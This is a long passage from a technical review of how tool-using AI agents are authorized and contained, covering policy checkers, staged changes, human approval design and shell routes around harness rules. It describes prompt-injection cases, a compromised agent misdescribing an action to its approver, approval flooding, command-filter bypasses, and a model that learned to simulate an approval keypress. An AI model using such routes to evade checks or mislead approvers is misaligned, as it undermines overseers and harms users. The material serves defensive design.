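3. Each stage has to mean what the model says it means. Suppose the agent searches for tickets that are "open or urgent" and the checker adds "and French" without brackets. Most query languages would read this as "open, or else urgent and French", and return open tickets from every office. If a connector can't be sure of joining two conditions correctly, it must refuse the search.
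4. Every alteration to a write must make it more restrictive. The checker can remove a field only if the stored value stays unchanged, and it can't fill in defaults. It also needs to know which direction is stricter for each number. A lower refund is stricter than a higher one, but a waiting period before deleting an account is stricter when it is longer.
5. Outside facts stay fixed during each decision, and a deferred call sends nothing. Otherwise, one rule might treat a ticket as routine while another, a moment later, treats it as critical. Conditions on what happens after approval also apply if the system later sends the call.

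The third condition is easy to break. In the researchers' own experiment, the mock ticket system mishandled a combined search in 116 trials, and in 65 of those the search became broader than intended. The fault was in the system behind the checker, so a company that tests only its policy files would miss it. The tests should also compare the records returned with those the policy allows.

The proofs describe a mathematical model, and the researchers used separate tests to compare the released code with that model. The release has little or no working code for some parts of the model. The prototype can hold a deferred call but never resumes it, and it does not limit an agent's total activity.

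### Labels, call rules and values with a history

OBPE judges each call by the agent that makes it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a sound decision has to consider who passed authority to whom together with where the content behind the call came from. OBPE deals mainly with authority, while three other systems use more information about the content or the task.

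SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, tracks content across a group of agents. Each tool has five labels. They record what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases have simpler labels. During each round, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for every transfer of information. If the support agent reads a ticket and then asks the billing agent for a refund, the graph contains this path:

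ticket tool → support agent → billing agent → refund tool

A rule consists of a pattern of arrows, conditions on the labels and an outcome. One published rule denies a write of moderate or high sensitivity if information from an untrustworthy external tool could have reached it by any path. Unlike OBPE, SEAgent allows a call if no rule matches. It can also ask the user, who can permanently allow the same pattern, so one hasty approval can weaken the policy for every later task.

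The graph shows that information could have reached a call, not that it influenced the call. In Ji and colleagues' tests, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, and SEAgent wrongly blocked the second step. The support agent would constantly have this problem, because customers write the tickets, which makes the text untrusted, and the agent reads a ticket before nearly every status change. If the company labels status changes as moderately sensitive, SEAgent blocks the agent's main job. If it labels them as low sensitivity, this rule no longer checks them. The company would have to write additional rules about the calls' arguments.

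SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph at the end of each round. If the next task needs earlier material, a model selects the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores the graph arrows that show their sources. This guards against the loss of labels that He and colleagues exploited, at least for text that passes through this history.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, concentrate on what the current task needs. Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool with particular arguments, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

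$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, makes this comparison. Anything that would allow a new call needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. After finding it, the agent learns that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. This requires three more tools, so the policy update that adds them waits for approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the next update restricts posts to that name. It takes effect immediately because it allows fewer calls than before. Later, a hostile message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits this, and adding one would require approval.

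The guarantee has a gap, because a narrower policy isn't necessarily a better one. If an attacker had supplied the wrong Slack name, restricting posts to the attacker's account would also have counted as narrowing. And if the model makes the first policy too broad, the solver will still check later changes against it.

Progent also supports fixed policies written by people, which take priority over the model's. Shi, He and colleagues state that adding the model's policy can never allow more than the fixed policy alone, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. When the fixed policy doesn't cover a call, the algorithm applies the model's policy, even though the fixed policy alone would have blocked the call by default. In OBPE, the owner's silence means denial. Progent does guarantee that an explicit ban stays in force, so a company using it should write explicit bans for refunds and settings.

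CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, attaches permissions to the data. It builds on the split between a planning model and a model that reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) illustrates this split with an email address. The planning model receives only a placeholder for the address, and ordinary code fills in the real value when it makes the tool call.

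That prevents the text from determining which tool is called, but a false address could still fill the placeholder. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL deals with this. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Every value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call. A policy might require, for example, that a new password come from the user and not from a web page.

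Such a policy would have stopped the earlier attack in which a false ID gave a stranger access to a house. But it would also have stopped the legitimate request, because the owner had asked the agent to take the daughter's ID from that same message. CaMeL can show that a value came from an untrusted source, but not whether the value is correct.

### One task under four designs

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to email a summary to the customer on ticket 4182 and then close the duplicates the ticket mentions. Against the earlier advice, the company has given the agent an email tool that accepts any address. The table lists four things that could go wrong and how each design would respond, based on its rules rather than a test.

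| What goes wrong | OBPE | SEAgent | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket tells the agent to ask the billing agent for a refund | Misses it if the billing agent may issue refunds | Catches it | Catches it if one policy covers both agents | Catches it |
| The ticket gives an attacker's address for the summary | Catches it if a rule compares the address with the customer's record | Blocks the email, but would also block an honest one | May miss it | Catches it if the policy requires a trusted address |
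| The agent closes an unrelated French ticket by mistake | Misses it | Misses it, or blocks every closure | Catches it only if the policy lists the right tickets | Misses it, or blocks every closure |
| The agent closes the duplicates before sending the summary | Misses it in the released version | Misses it | Catches it only if closing needs a later approval | Misses it |

In the first row, OBPE receives a refund request from the billing agent, which is entitled to make one. OBPE does not control messages between agents, so the billing agent becomes a confused deputy. SEAgent can trace the request back to the ticket. CaMeL keeps the ticket's text from reaching the planning model, so the plan contains no message to the billing agent.

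OBPE does better in the second row because it can check the address against a fact that the attacker doesn't control. It would block the wrong address and allow the right one, even if the right one came from the ticket. CaMeL would reject either address unless it came from a trusted source. An email action with no address argument would be better still, because none of the four designs would then need to check an address.

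The last row is about order, and a rule that looks only at the current call will often miss it. CaMeLoT adds a check of the entire plan before CaMeL runs any tool. The company could require that, on every possible path through the plan, the agent closes no ticket until it has sent the email:

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{close}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{email}].$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". If a plan breaks the rule, the check produces an example of a path that breaks it, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. Their check caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them, so the score illustrates a difference between the two systems but doesn't measure its size. Checking in advance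 is also limited because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are known only when the agent runs.

A company could combine these designs. For the support agent, OBPE's ceiling is the best place to start because it does not depend on a model's interpretation of the task or on labels for every source. If the agent can contact the billing agent, the company should also track requests across both. CaMeL's records are worth adding where an argument from untrusted text, such as a payment address, could do real damage.

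### Can a policy know what the user wanted?

None of the designs reliably prevents the agent from closing the wrong French ticket. The agent is allowed to close French tickets, the employee did ask it to close some, and the mistaken call looks exactly like a correct one. The same objection applies to policies for agents more generally, because it is hard to know in advance what a task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often leave details for the agent to discover. A policy broad enough to cover all those details will allow some harmful actions, while a narrow one will block useful work.

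One answer, proposed by Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, is to define intent as the request in the user's own message rather than as a state of mind. Their gateway turns that message into a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action, the records and the size of change that the request justifies. It doesn't use attachments, web pages or the agent's own earlier replies to create the certificate. For example, if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects one of 2,350.

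This could stop the agent from resolving ticket 4182 when asked only for a summary. The certificate would cover reading and summarising, so the gateway would refuse the status change. For the duplicates, the gateway could issue two certificates. The first would let the agent find the duplicates and show them to the employee. The second would let it close only the tickets the employee picked.

The certificate can be wrong, though, because a model may help to write it. Zhu and Wang therefore separate two guarantees. First, the certificate can narrow the company's standing policy but never widen it, even if the gateway completely misinterprets the request, as long as every call goes through the gateway. Second, the agent stays within what the user asked for, but only if the certificate matches the request and the gateway correctly predicts what each action will do. In their trials, no unsafe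 change went through, but some certificates were too broad and the gateway accepted drafts of changes that nobody had requested.

The first guarantee has the same form as OBPE's, and it is the best reply to the objection. It caps what the agent can do regardless of what the user wanted, so it limits the damage even when every other part of the system gets the request wrong. If an attacker takes full control of the French support agent, the worst they can do through this interface is set French tickets to the wrong status. That would annoy customers and take an afternoon to repair, but the attacker couldn't issue a refund or touch a German ticket. The company can work out this limit in advance by reading the owner's policy, without predicting what anyone will ask.

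This reply works well for the support agent because its ordinary job requires so little authority. It is less convincing for the billing agent, which has to issue refunds. Suppose the owner caps each refund at €50. An attacker who controls the agent could still request 1,000 of them, for a total of

$$1{,}000 \times €50 = €50{,}000,$$

and every call would be within the limit. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness without an attacker. An agent recovering from an error may extend its work from one account to every account, while a check on each call finds nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues list limits on total activity among the main unsolved problems in this field. The company can at least keep a daily total in the checker and refuse refunds beyond it.

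The ceiling also depends on the people who set it, because OBPE will enforce the owner's policy exactly even if it is too generous. Software can find rules that conflict or never apply, but it can't determine that a €50 limit should have been €20. For the billing agent, any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, since a customer may have a good claim to €400. The owner can have the checker defer larger refunds to someone who knows the case.

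## Staging changes so the agent cannot commit them itself

When the checker defers a €400 refund, the agent has proposed a change and somebody else decides whether to apply it. A company can handle many other changes the same way. The agent works on a staged version of the data, and a separate program or a person commits the result.

Staging also reveals some mistakes that checks on single calls miss. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to close one customer's three duplicate tickets, and it tries to close all 40 tickets about the same outage. The checker allows all 40 calls because each one is permitted. A person reviewing the staged result can see that the agent would close 37 tickets too many.

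### Proposing a change to shared data

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to several agents that share one structured record of a task. The agents read parts of the record and return patches instead of sending each other messages. A patch is a list of edits, each naming a field and usually a new value. Only the kernel, an ordinary program with no language model, can change the record.

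Let $S$ be the current record, $\Delta$ an agent's patch and $W_a$ the list of fields that agent $a$ may write. The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy,

$$\hat{S} = \text{Apply}(S, \Delta),$$

and commits it only if

$$\text{Syntax}(\Delta) \land \text{Auth}(\Delta, W_a) \land (\hat{S} \neq \bot) \land \text{Valid}(\hat{S}) \land \text{Inv}(S, \Delta, \hat{S}).$$

Here $\bot$ means the patch could not be applied. Suppose the company keeps its tickets in such a record, and the support agent proposes to set ticket 4182 to "resolved" and add a note.

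1. The kernel checks that the patch is well formed and uses only permitted kinds of edit. By default, agents can add and replace values but not remove them.
2. It checks that the support agent may write to both fields. If the patch also tried to approve a refund, the kernel would reject all of it here.
3. It applies the patch to the copy. The agent can include a test, such as "the status is still open", which makes the patch fail if a colleague has changed the ticket in the meantime.
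4. It checks the finished copy against the schema, which lists the allowed fields and their types, and against any rules about the change as a whole. One rule might be that every resolved ticket needs a note.
5. If everything passes, the copy becomes the new record. Otherwise the record stays as it was, and the kernel logs the rejected patch with the reason.

The copy is useful because some rules concern several fields at once. If the kernel edited the real ticket one field at a time, the ticket would briefly be resolved without a note, and a crash at that moment would leave it that way.

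The researchers injected 200 faults of each kind into PatchBoard and into two simpler systems in which agents shared a record without the kernel. The table shows how often each kind of fault got into the accepted record.

| Fault | Plain shared record | Structured shared record | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed patch | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
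| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The kernel checks for exactly those faults, so the zeros are expected and mainly show that the code works. The false claims are more informative, because a false statement can have the right type and be in the right field. For example, the kernel would accept a note that the customer had confirmed the fix even if the customer had not.

PatchBoard mostly aims for reliability. It completed 85 per cent of 630 runs of simulated household tasks, compared with 62 and 31 per cent for two other multi-agent frameworks. It has a security weakness at the start, when a language model called the Architect reads the user's request and writes both the schema and each agent's permissions. The kernel checks only that these have a valid form. A company that wants protection against hostile text should write the permissions itself.

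Permissions can also change during a task if they are part of the shared state. A single proposal might give the support agent the right to approve refunds and then approve one. The Continuity Kernel, which He and Yu (2026) describe in *Beyond Memory*, checks every proposal against the permissions that applied before it, so the new right doesn't apply to the refund. Each proposal also identifies the version of the state it started from, and the kernel rejects it if that version is no longer current. He and Yu tested a small model of the protocol by computer and found no violation in 2.8 million reachable states.

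*The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (Abebayew, 2025) had proposed a simpler arrangement. The agent receives a map of the system, such as a list of files without their contents, and asks for the contents it needs. To delete a file, it writes "delete" in the request field beside that file's entry. A trusted program deletes the file if the request is valid, and otherwise leaves everything unchanged.

These requests are declarative. They specify the desired result and the trusted program chooses the commands, so the agent can't slip in a shell command. But the design is closer to the typed actions of a checked interface than to staging, because the program carries out a valid request immediately, without anyone inspecting the result first. Abebayew also doesn't define what makes a request valid.

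Abebayew tested the design's reliability on three programming tasks with seven models, but did not test it against attacks. Agents completed 73 per cent of the work on average, compared with 58 per cent for the next-best method. They took 0.8 actions per run based on false beliefs about the system, compared with 3.1. The improvement is clear, but Abebayew exaggerates it by calling a fourfold difference an order of magnitude.

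### Staging files

Files are harder to stage than records because a coding agent can change them through any program it runs. Zhong and colleagues built the filesystem YoloFS after studying 290 reports of damage by agents. It sits between the agent's programs and the real disk, so it catches a deletion whether the agent used a delete command, a Python script or a build tool.

For each path the agent has changed, YoloFS keeps one of three entries: a staged file with new contents, a pointer to something on the real disk, or a marker that nothing is there. Suppose a folder `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`, and the agent performs six operations.

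| The agent | YoloFS |
|---|---|
| Empties `a/x` | Points `a/x` to a new, empty staged file |
| Writes new text to `a/x` | Puts the text in the staged file |
| Deletes `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent |
| Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to the staged file and marks `a/x` as absent |
| Creates a folder `c` | Points `c` to a new staged folder |
| Moves the folder `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the real folder `a` and marks `a` as absent |

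The agent now finds only `z` and the edited `y` in `c/b`. On the real disk, folder `a` still has its three original files. The user sees a summary of the net effect: `a` has moved to `c/b`, `x` has been deleted and `y` has changed. They can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged.

Renaming or moving a file copies no data, so it stays fast even for huge files. By contrast, OverlayFS, the usual Linux tool for keeping changes in a separate layer, copies the whole file to rename it.

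Only the user can commit changes. The part of YoloFS inside the operating system identifies the agent's processes and blocks them from committing changes, altering access rules or answering permission requests. This is more reliable than requiring a keypress for approval, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview learned to simulate.

After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can still see what happened.

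### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Some commands were readable scripts, others called a chain of further scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The researchers did not tell the agents to look out for damage.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the job. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as a normal part of deployment.

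The changes in those three tasks were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. But the experiment had no human users, and someone who trusted the agent might have made the same mistake. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so there were few other changes to obscure a bad one. The test is good evidence that showing agents the effects of their commands helps them correct accidents. It did not include an attacker, who might tell the agent to leave the damage alone.

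The second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Permission requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's requests, partly because it asks about paths instead of commands. A user who allows access to a folder doesn't have to decide again when the agent uses a different command there. However, that count excludes the final review. If a user reviewed and committed after each of these small tasks, the total would be about 1.4 interactions per task, more than Claude Code alone required. YoloFS therefore reduces interactions only when one review covers many operations.

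YoloFS added little overhead in tests. It read and wrote a large staged file at within 2 per cent of the speed of ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it. In a longer test on the Linux source code, it matched ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Checkpoints without a review

Other systems save an agent's state so that they can restore it, but no one approves the changes. DeltaBox, by Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), saves files and running programs together. Rolling back only the files can leave a running program holding in memory file contents that no longer exist, while rolling back only the program can leave files in place that it hasn't yet created.

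DeltaBox is fast because it saves only the changes an agent makes between steps, which are small. In the researchers' measurements, an average step changed 12 per cent of the memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files. A checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds of work, done while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and a rollback takes about 2 milliseconds. On the same tasks, E2B, an existing sandbox service, took about 1,070 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback.

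DeltaBox is designed to be fast so that an agent can try many solutions and return to the most promising one, or so that many copies of a task can run during training. The search program chooses which state to continue from. DeltaBox's checkpoints don't include a human review, but a company could add one by running the agent in DeltaBox and copying out only the files a reviewer has approved.

The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) commits changes automatically. It blocks commands on a list of dangerous commands and lets harmless ones through. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command reports an error, and deletes the copy if the command ends with exit code 0, the usual signal that a program finished normally.

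This works for an installation that fails halfway. In Yan's tests, the sandbox restored the folder after all 20 induced failures. But a cleanup script that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes normally, so the sandbox would make the deletion permanent. It probably wouldn't have prevented most of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' 11 tasks.

Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 per cent, which does not match the timings in the same paper. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, so the overhead was

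$$\frac{6.51 - 4.69}{4.69} \approx 39\%.$$

Most of the extra time went on copying a 250-megabyte folder, so it would grow with the project.

| System | What it can restore | What makes a change permanent |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | The shared record | The kernel, if the patch passes its checks |
| Abebayew's design | Nothing, once a request has run | The trusted program, as soon as a request is valid |
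| YoloFS | Files | The user |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | No separate step |
| Yan's sandbox | The project folder | An exit code of 0 |

### Effects that staging cannot undo

A system can discard a change completely only while it controls everything the change has touched. Yan concedes that restoring a folder cannot un-send a web request. The same is true of an email to a customer, a payment, or an update to another company's database. Reading can be irreversible too. If the agent has read a password, discarding the staged files does not remove it from the model's context or from the logs of whoever runs the model.

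A company can handle such effects by delaying the action, compensating for it afterward, or asking someone first. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay and compensation. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and deletes the email.

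In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on developers classifying each tool correctly. If they label an email tool as reversible, Atomix will send the message immediately.

Compensation often cannot reverse every effect of a change. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people can see the booking before Atomix cancels it. A change can also trigger other effects that its developer forgot. Reopening ticket 4182 restores its status, but the ticket system may have emailed the customer when the ticket closed to say that the problem was fixed.

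Delay doesn't work when the agent needs the result to continue. If the support agent has to ask a customer a question and the email is held until the end of the task, the answer never arrives. Delay also can't guarantee that several outside actions all succeed. If Atomix releases two payments at commit, one might succeed and the other fail, because no program on the company's side can make two unrelated banks complete or reject their payments together.

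| Effect | Suitable treatment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email with a summary | Hold it until the task passes its checks | The summary arrives late |
| Hotel booking | Book it, and cancel if the task fails | The hotel charges a fee |
| Ticket closure | Reopen the ticket | The customer has already received an automatic email |
| Large refund | Ask first | The approver misjudges the case |
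| Reading a stored password | Ask first | After an approved read, only replacing the password removes the risk |

YoloFS uses the last of these treatments for private files. When a program tries to read the user's login key for other machines, YoloFS pauses the program and asks whether to allow the read. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

After a crash, the system may also have no record of whether a payment went through, and sending it again could pay the customer twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the payment that lets the bank recognise and ignore a repeat.

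### Checking the whole task before anything leaves

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks the whole task before releasing either. It also records which results the agent used to produce which later ones.

In one Cordon example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step is normal, but the summary might disclose the key in a form that a filter wouldn't recognise. Cordon's record connects the message to the logs, so its check can stop the message before anyone receives it.

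Cordon stopped the forbidden effect in all 45 test workflows. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. The comparison favours Cordon because its researchers designed the workflows around risks that only become visible across several steps and used simplified versions of the other defences. The tests do show that such risks exist and that a check at the end can catch them.

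In one test, a cleanup command deleted an unusually large number of files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them because they exceeded a limit. A similar limit would catch the support agent's 40 closures without the program having to understand what the employee wanted.

### What a safe approval needs

Some decisions still need a person's approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this approval step with two-factor login, which adds security only if someone who steals the password can't also produce the second code. Similarly, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. A safe approval of the €400 refund would go as follows.

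1. The checker stores the complete request where the agent can't alter it, and computes a fingerprint of it. Changing the amount or the recipient would produce a different fingerprint. If $\Delta$ is the approved request, $\Delta'$ the one about to run and $H$ the function that computes fingerprints, the checker proceeds only if $H(\Delta') = H(\Delta)$.
2. Ordinary code writes the message that the approver sees, using the stored request. The agent may add an explanation, but in a box that marks it as untrusted.
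3. Someone with the authority to approve refunds answers through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write to. Millstone and colleagues add that the approver should only be able to release the request, not rewrite it or override a ban by the data's owner.
4. The approval expires. If nobody answers in time, the checker denies the request.
5. The checker marks the approval as used in the same step that releases the payment, so neither the agent nor an automatic retry can use it again.
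6. Just before paying, the checker looks again at anything that may have changed.

The second step matters because an agent can describe its own action misleadingly. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a report to go to their boss, and the compromised agent secretly added another recipient. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the request. All 15 approved it when the agent wrote the description and left out the extra recipient, but all 15 refused when ordinary code wrote the description from the actual request.

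With the trusted description, the models caught 98 per cent of all the attacks in that experiment, up from 30 per cent without it. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder the researchers had left in the test material.

For the third step, Kodathala and colleagues point to a failure in Shapira's laboratory study. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the outsider who had requested the reset answered both times. The second check did not help because the agent never established who was answering. A prompt on the user's phone is one way to separate the approver from the agent. In the experiments, it had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, though it should help if the agent takes over that machine.

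The last step checks for changes that happen while a request is waiting. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose supplier the company then blocks. The request hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches, but the payment should no longer go ahead. For the refund, the checker should confirm that nobody has already paid it and that the approver still has the right to approve it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends doing these checks and using up the approval in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between.

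Kodathala and colleagues examined ten current products for running agents. In four of the eight they were able to test for this, an action could be altered after the user approved it. None of the ten produced a record that an outsider could use to verify what the user had approved.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) saves each requested write as a draft by default, unless someone has allowed that tool to run automatically for a limited time. For high-risk actions, it also previews the likely impact and won't run the action automatically if the request no longer matches that preview.

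### Approval fatigue

All these precautions fail if the approver stops reading. Zhong and colleagues note that a single session can produce hundreds of prompts, which helps explain why some users in their reports approved everything automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A harness therefore shouldn't treat 20 approvals in a row as evidence that the user no longer wants to be asked.

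An attacker can exploit a human approver's fatigue by making the agent send requests until the approver accepts one. Kodathala and colleagues' defence limits the number of waiting requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still worked 45 to 60 per cent of the time against a simulated human approver. They tested no real people, so the result depends on their assumptions about how people tire, but it suggests that limits on volume aren't enough.

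One remedy is to check only the steps that change something. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, shows how quickly false alarms build up otherwise. If a reviewer wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false stop in a 25-step task is

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 72\%.$$

If only three of those steps change anything and the reviewer checks only those, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$.

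Even then, cautious checks can create a lot of work. Abrich tested this approach on 52 runs of administrative tasks in healthcare, using agents that operated programs through the screen. The share of runs in which the agent wrongly reported success fell from 62 to 2 per cent. But the system paused 45 of the 52 runs for a person, and the share it completed correctly without help fell from 38 to 12 per cent.

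Another remedy is to have the user review all the changes in a batch at the end. The user makes one decision instead of dozens, and sees what the commands did instead of having to guess their effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A batch can supply that information by showing, for example, that the agent closed 40 tickets, when closing any one of them would look harmless.

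People may also fail to review batches carefully. They tend to skim long lists, and one harmful change is easy to miss among 300 reasonable ones. By the end of a session, the user also wants the finished work, and rejecting it may mean starting again. Zhong and colleagues measured how often their system interrupted users, but not whether users noticed bad changes in the final review. Batch review probably relieves users of constant prompts, but it may not make each decision more careful.

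The review should put deletions, payments and changes outside the expected area at the top, and let the user reject one item without losing the rest. Rules can also settle some decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that people write in plain language about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things.

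For the support agent, the company could commit single status changes immediately and keep the old value, since staff asked to approve each one would soon click "approve" without looking. If a task changes more than five tickets, the checker could stage the changes, show the list to the employee who requested them, and hold any emails until that employee decides. Refunds above €50 would go to a supervisor, and the checker would add up the refunds for each customer so that the billing agent couldn't split a large one to avoid review.

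## Closing the routes around the interface

The checker, the staged changes and the approvals depend on the agent having no other way to change the data. If the support agent's machine also has a shell and a file containing the database password, the agent can log in and edit tickets directly, without going through the checker. The company has to find every such route, including any that aren't on the agent's list of tools.

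### Listing every path to the data

It helps to draw a diagram with a point for the agent and for every program, file, credential and service around it. An arrow goes from one point to another if the first can run, alter, log in with or send requests to the second. Let $G$ be this diagram, $A$ the agent, $c$ the checker and $P$ the protected state. Nobody can bypass the checker if

$$P \notin \text{Reach}(A,\; G \setminus \{c\}),$$

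where Reach is everything the agent can get to by following arrows after the company deletes the checker from the diagram. If $P$ includes the checker's code, rules and credential, the same test covers tampering.

Starting from the agent's tools and working forwards is likely to miss paths, so the company should start from the data and work backwards.

1. List the protected state. For the support agent, this is the tickets, customer records, payments, settings and permissions, along with the checker itself.
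2. For each item, find every account that can change it, where that account's credentials are stored and which programs use them. The ticket database may turn out to have a backup job and an old import script as well as the checker.
3. For each of those programs, ask whether the agent can run it, send it a request or write a file that it later reads.
4. Mark each path as checked, denied or absent. A checked path goes through the checker. On a denied path, something outside the agent's control refuses the request. An absent path has a missing link, such as a shell that the harness doesn't have.
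5. Repeat the audit whenever a tool, permission or software version changes.

Removing a route around the interface is usually better than denying requests to use it. A denial depends on the program that refuses the request, so that program also has to meet Anderson's requirements, and an operating system is too large to meet them all.

### Why a shell defeats rules on tools

In the 290 public reports, the most common guardrail failure was a rule that covered the harness's own tools but not its shell. When the agent runs a shell command, a different program opens the file, so the harness can't compare the file's path with its list of forbidden ones. An agent that is blocked from reading a password file with a built-in tool can therefore still read it through the shell. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, so agents use the shell for everything else. Zhong and colleagues note that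 some recent designs give the agent nothing but a shell.

Most harnesses try to close this gap by filtering the text of commands. Let $E(c, s)$ now be the effect of command $c$ when the system is in state $s$. For many commands, there are two states such that

$$E(c, s_1) \text{ is harmless but } E(c, s_2) \text{ is harmful}.$$

A filter that checks only $c$ returns the same result in both states, so it must either block harmless work or allow harm. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever `setup.py` contains, and the agent may have just rewritten that file. A program can also delete a file in countless ways, and a filter that bans deletion has to detect all of them.

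A command that sounds read-only may still have other effects. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Codex ran one Git command without asking because its name suggested it only displayed information, although some arguments made it do more. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0. Slides from the security conference Black Hat (2026) report 26 command-injection flaws in 16 coding agents, with at least one in each of the six harnesses compared below. In their example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, a parser detected only the harmless part of a command that also started another program.

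The company can leave out the shell because the support agent doesn't need one. A coding agent usually does, so the operating system has to limit what the agent's commands can do.

### How six coding harnesses compare

This table shows the defaults Zhong and colleagues recorded in their 2026 paper, and the rules users could add for the built-in tools.

| Harness | Built-in tools, writing inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Users' own rules for built-in tools | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
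|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | By path or tool | Yes | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing | None | Yes | On, with an offer to rerun without it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | By path or tool | Yes | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | By tool | Yes | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | A best-effort list of blocked files | No | On, with an offer to rerun without it |
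| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks | None | Yes | Optional |

Gemini CLI and Copilot looked strictest because they blocked their built-in tools from accessing anything outside the project. The block did not cover shell commands, so unless the user had switched on the sandbox, a command that passed the filter could write anywhere the user could. Cursor had much looser rules for its tools and relied mainly on its sandbox. OpenCode had no sandbox, so a command that got past its filter ran with the user's full permissions.

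Codex has changed since then. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that set access for each path, so an administrator can let the agent write to a project while keeping one settings folder read-only and hiding files that hold secrets. The agent's commands have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a central settings file that allows only the two sandboxed modes, so an employee who is tired of approval prompts can't select a mode without a sandbox.

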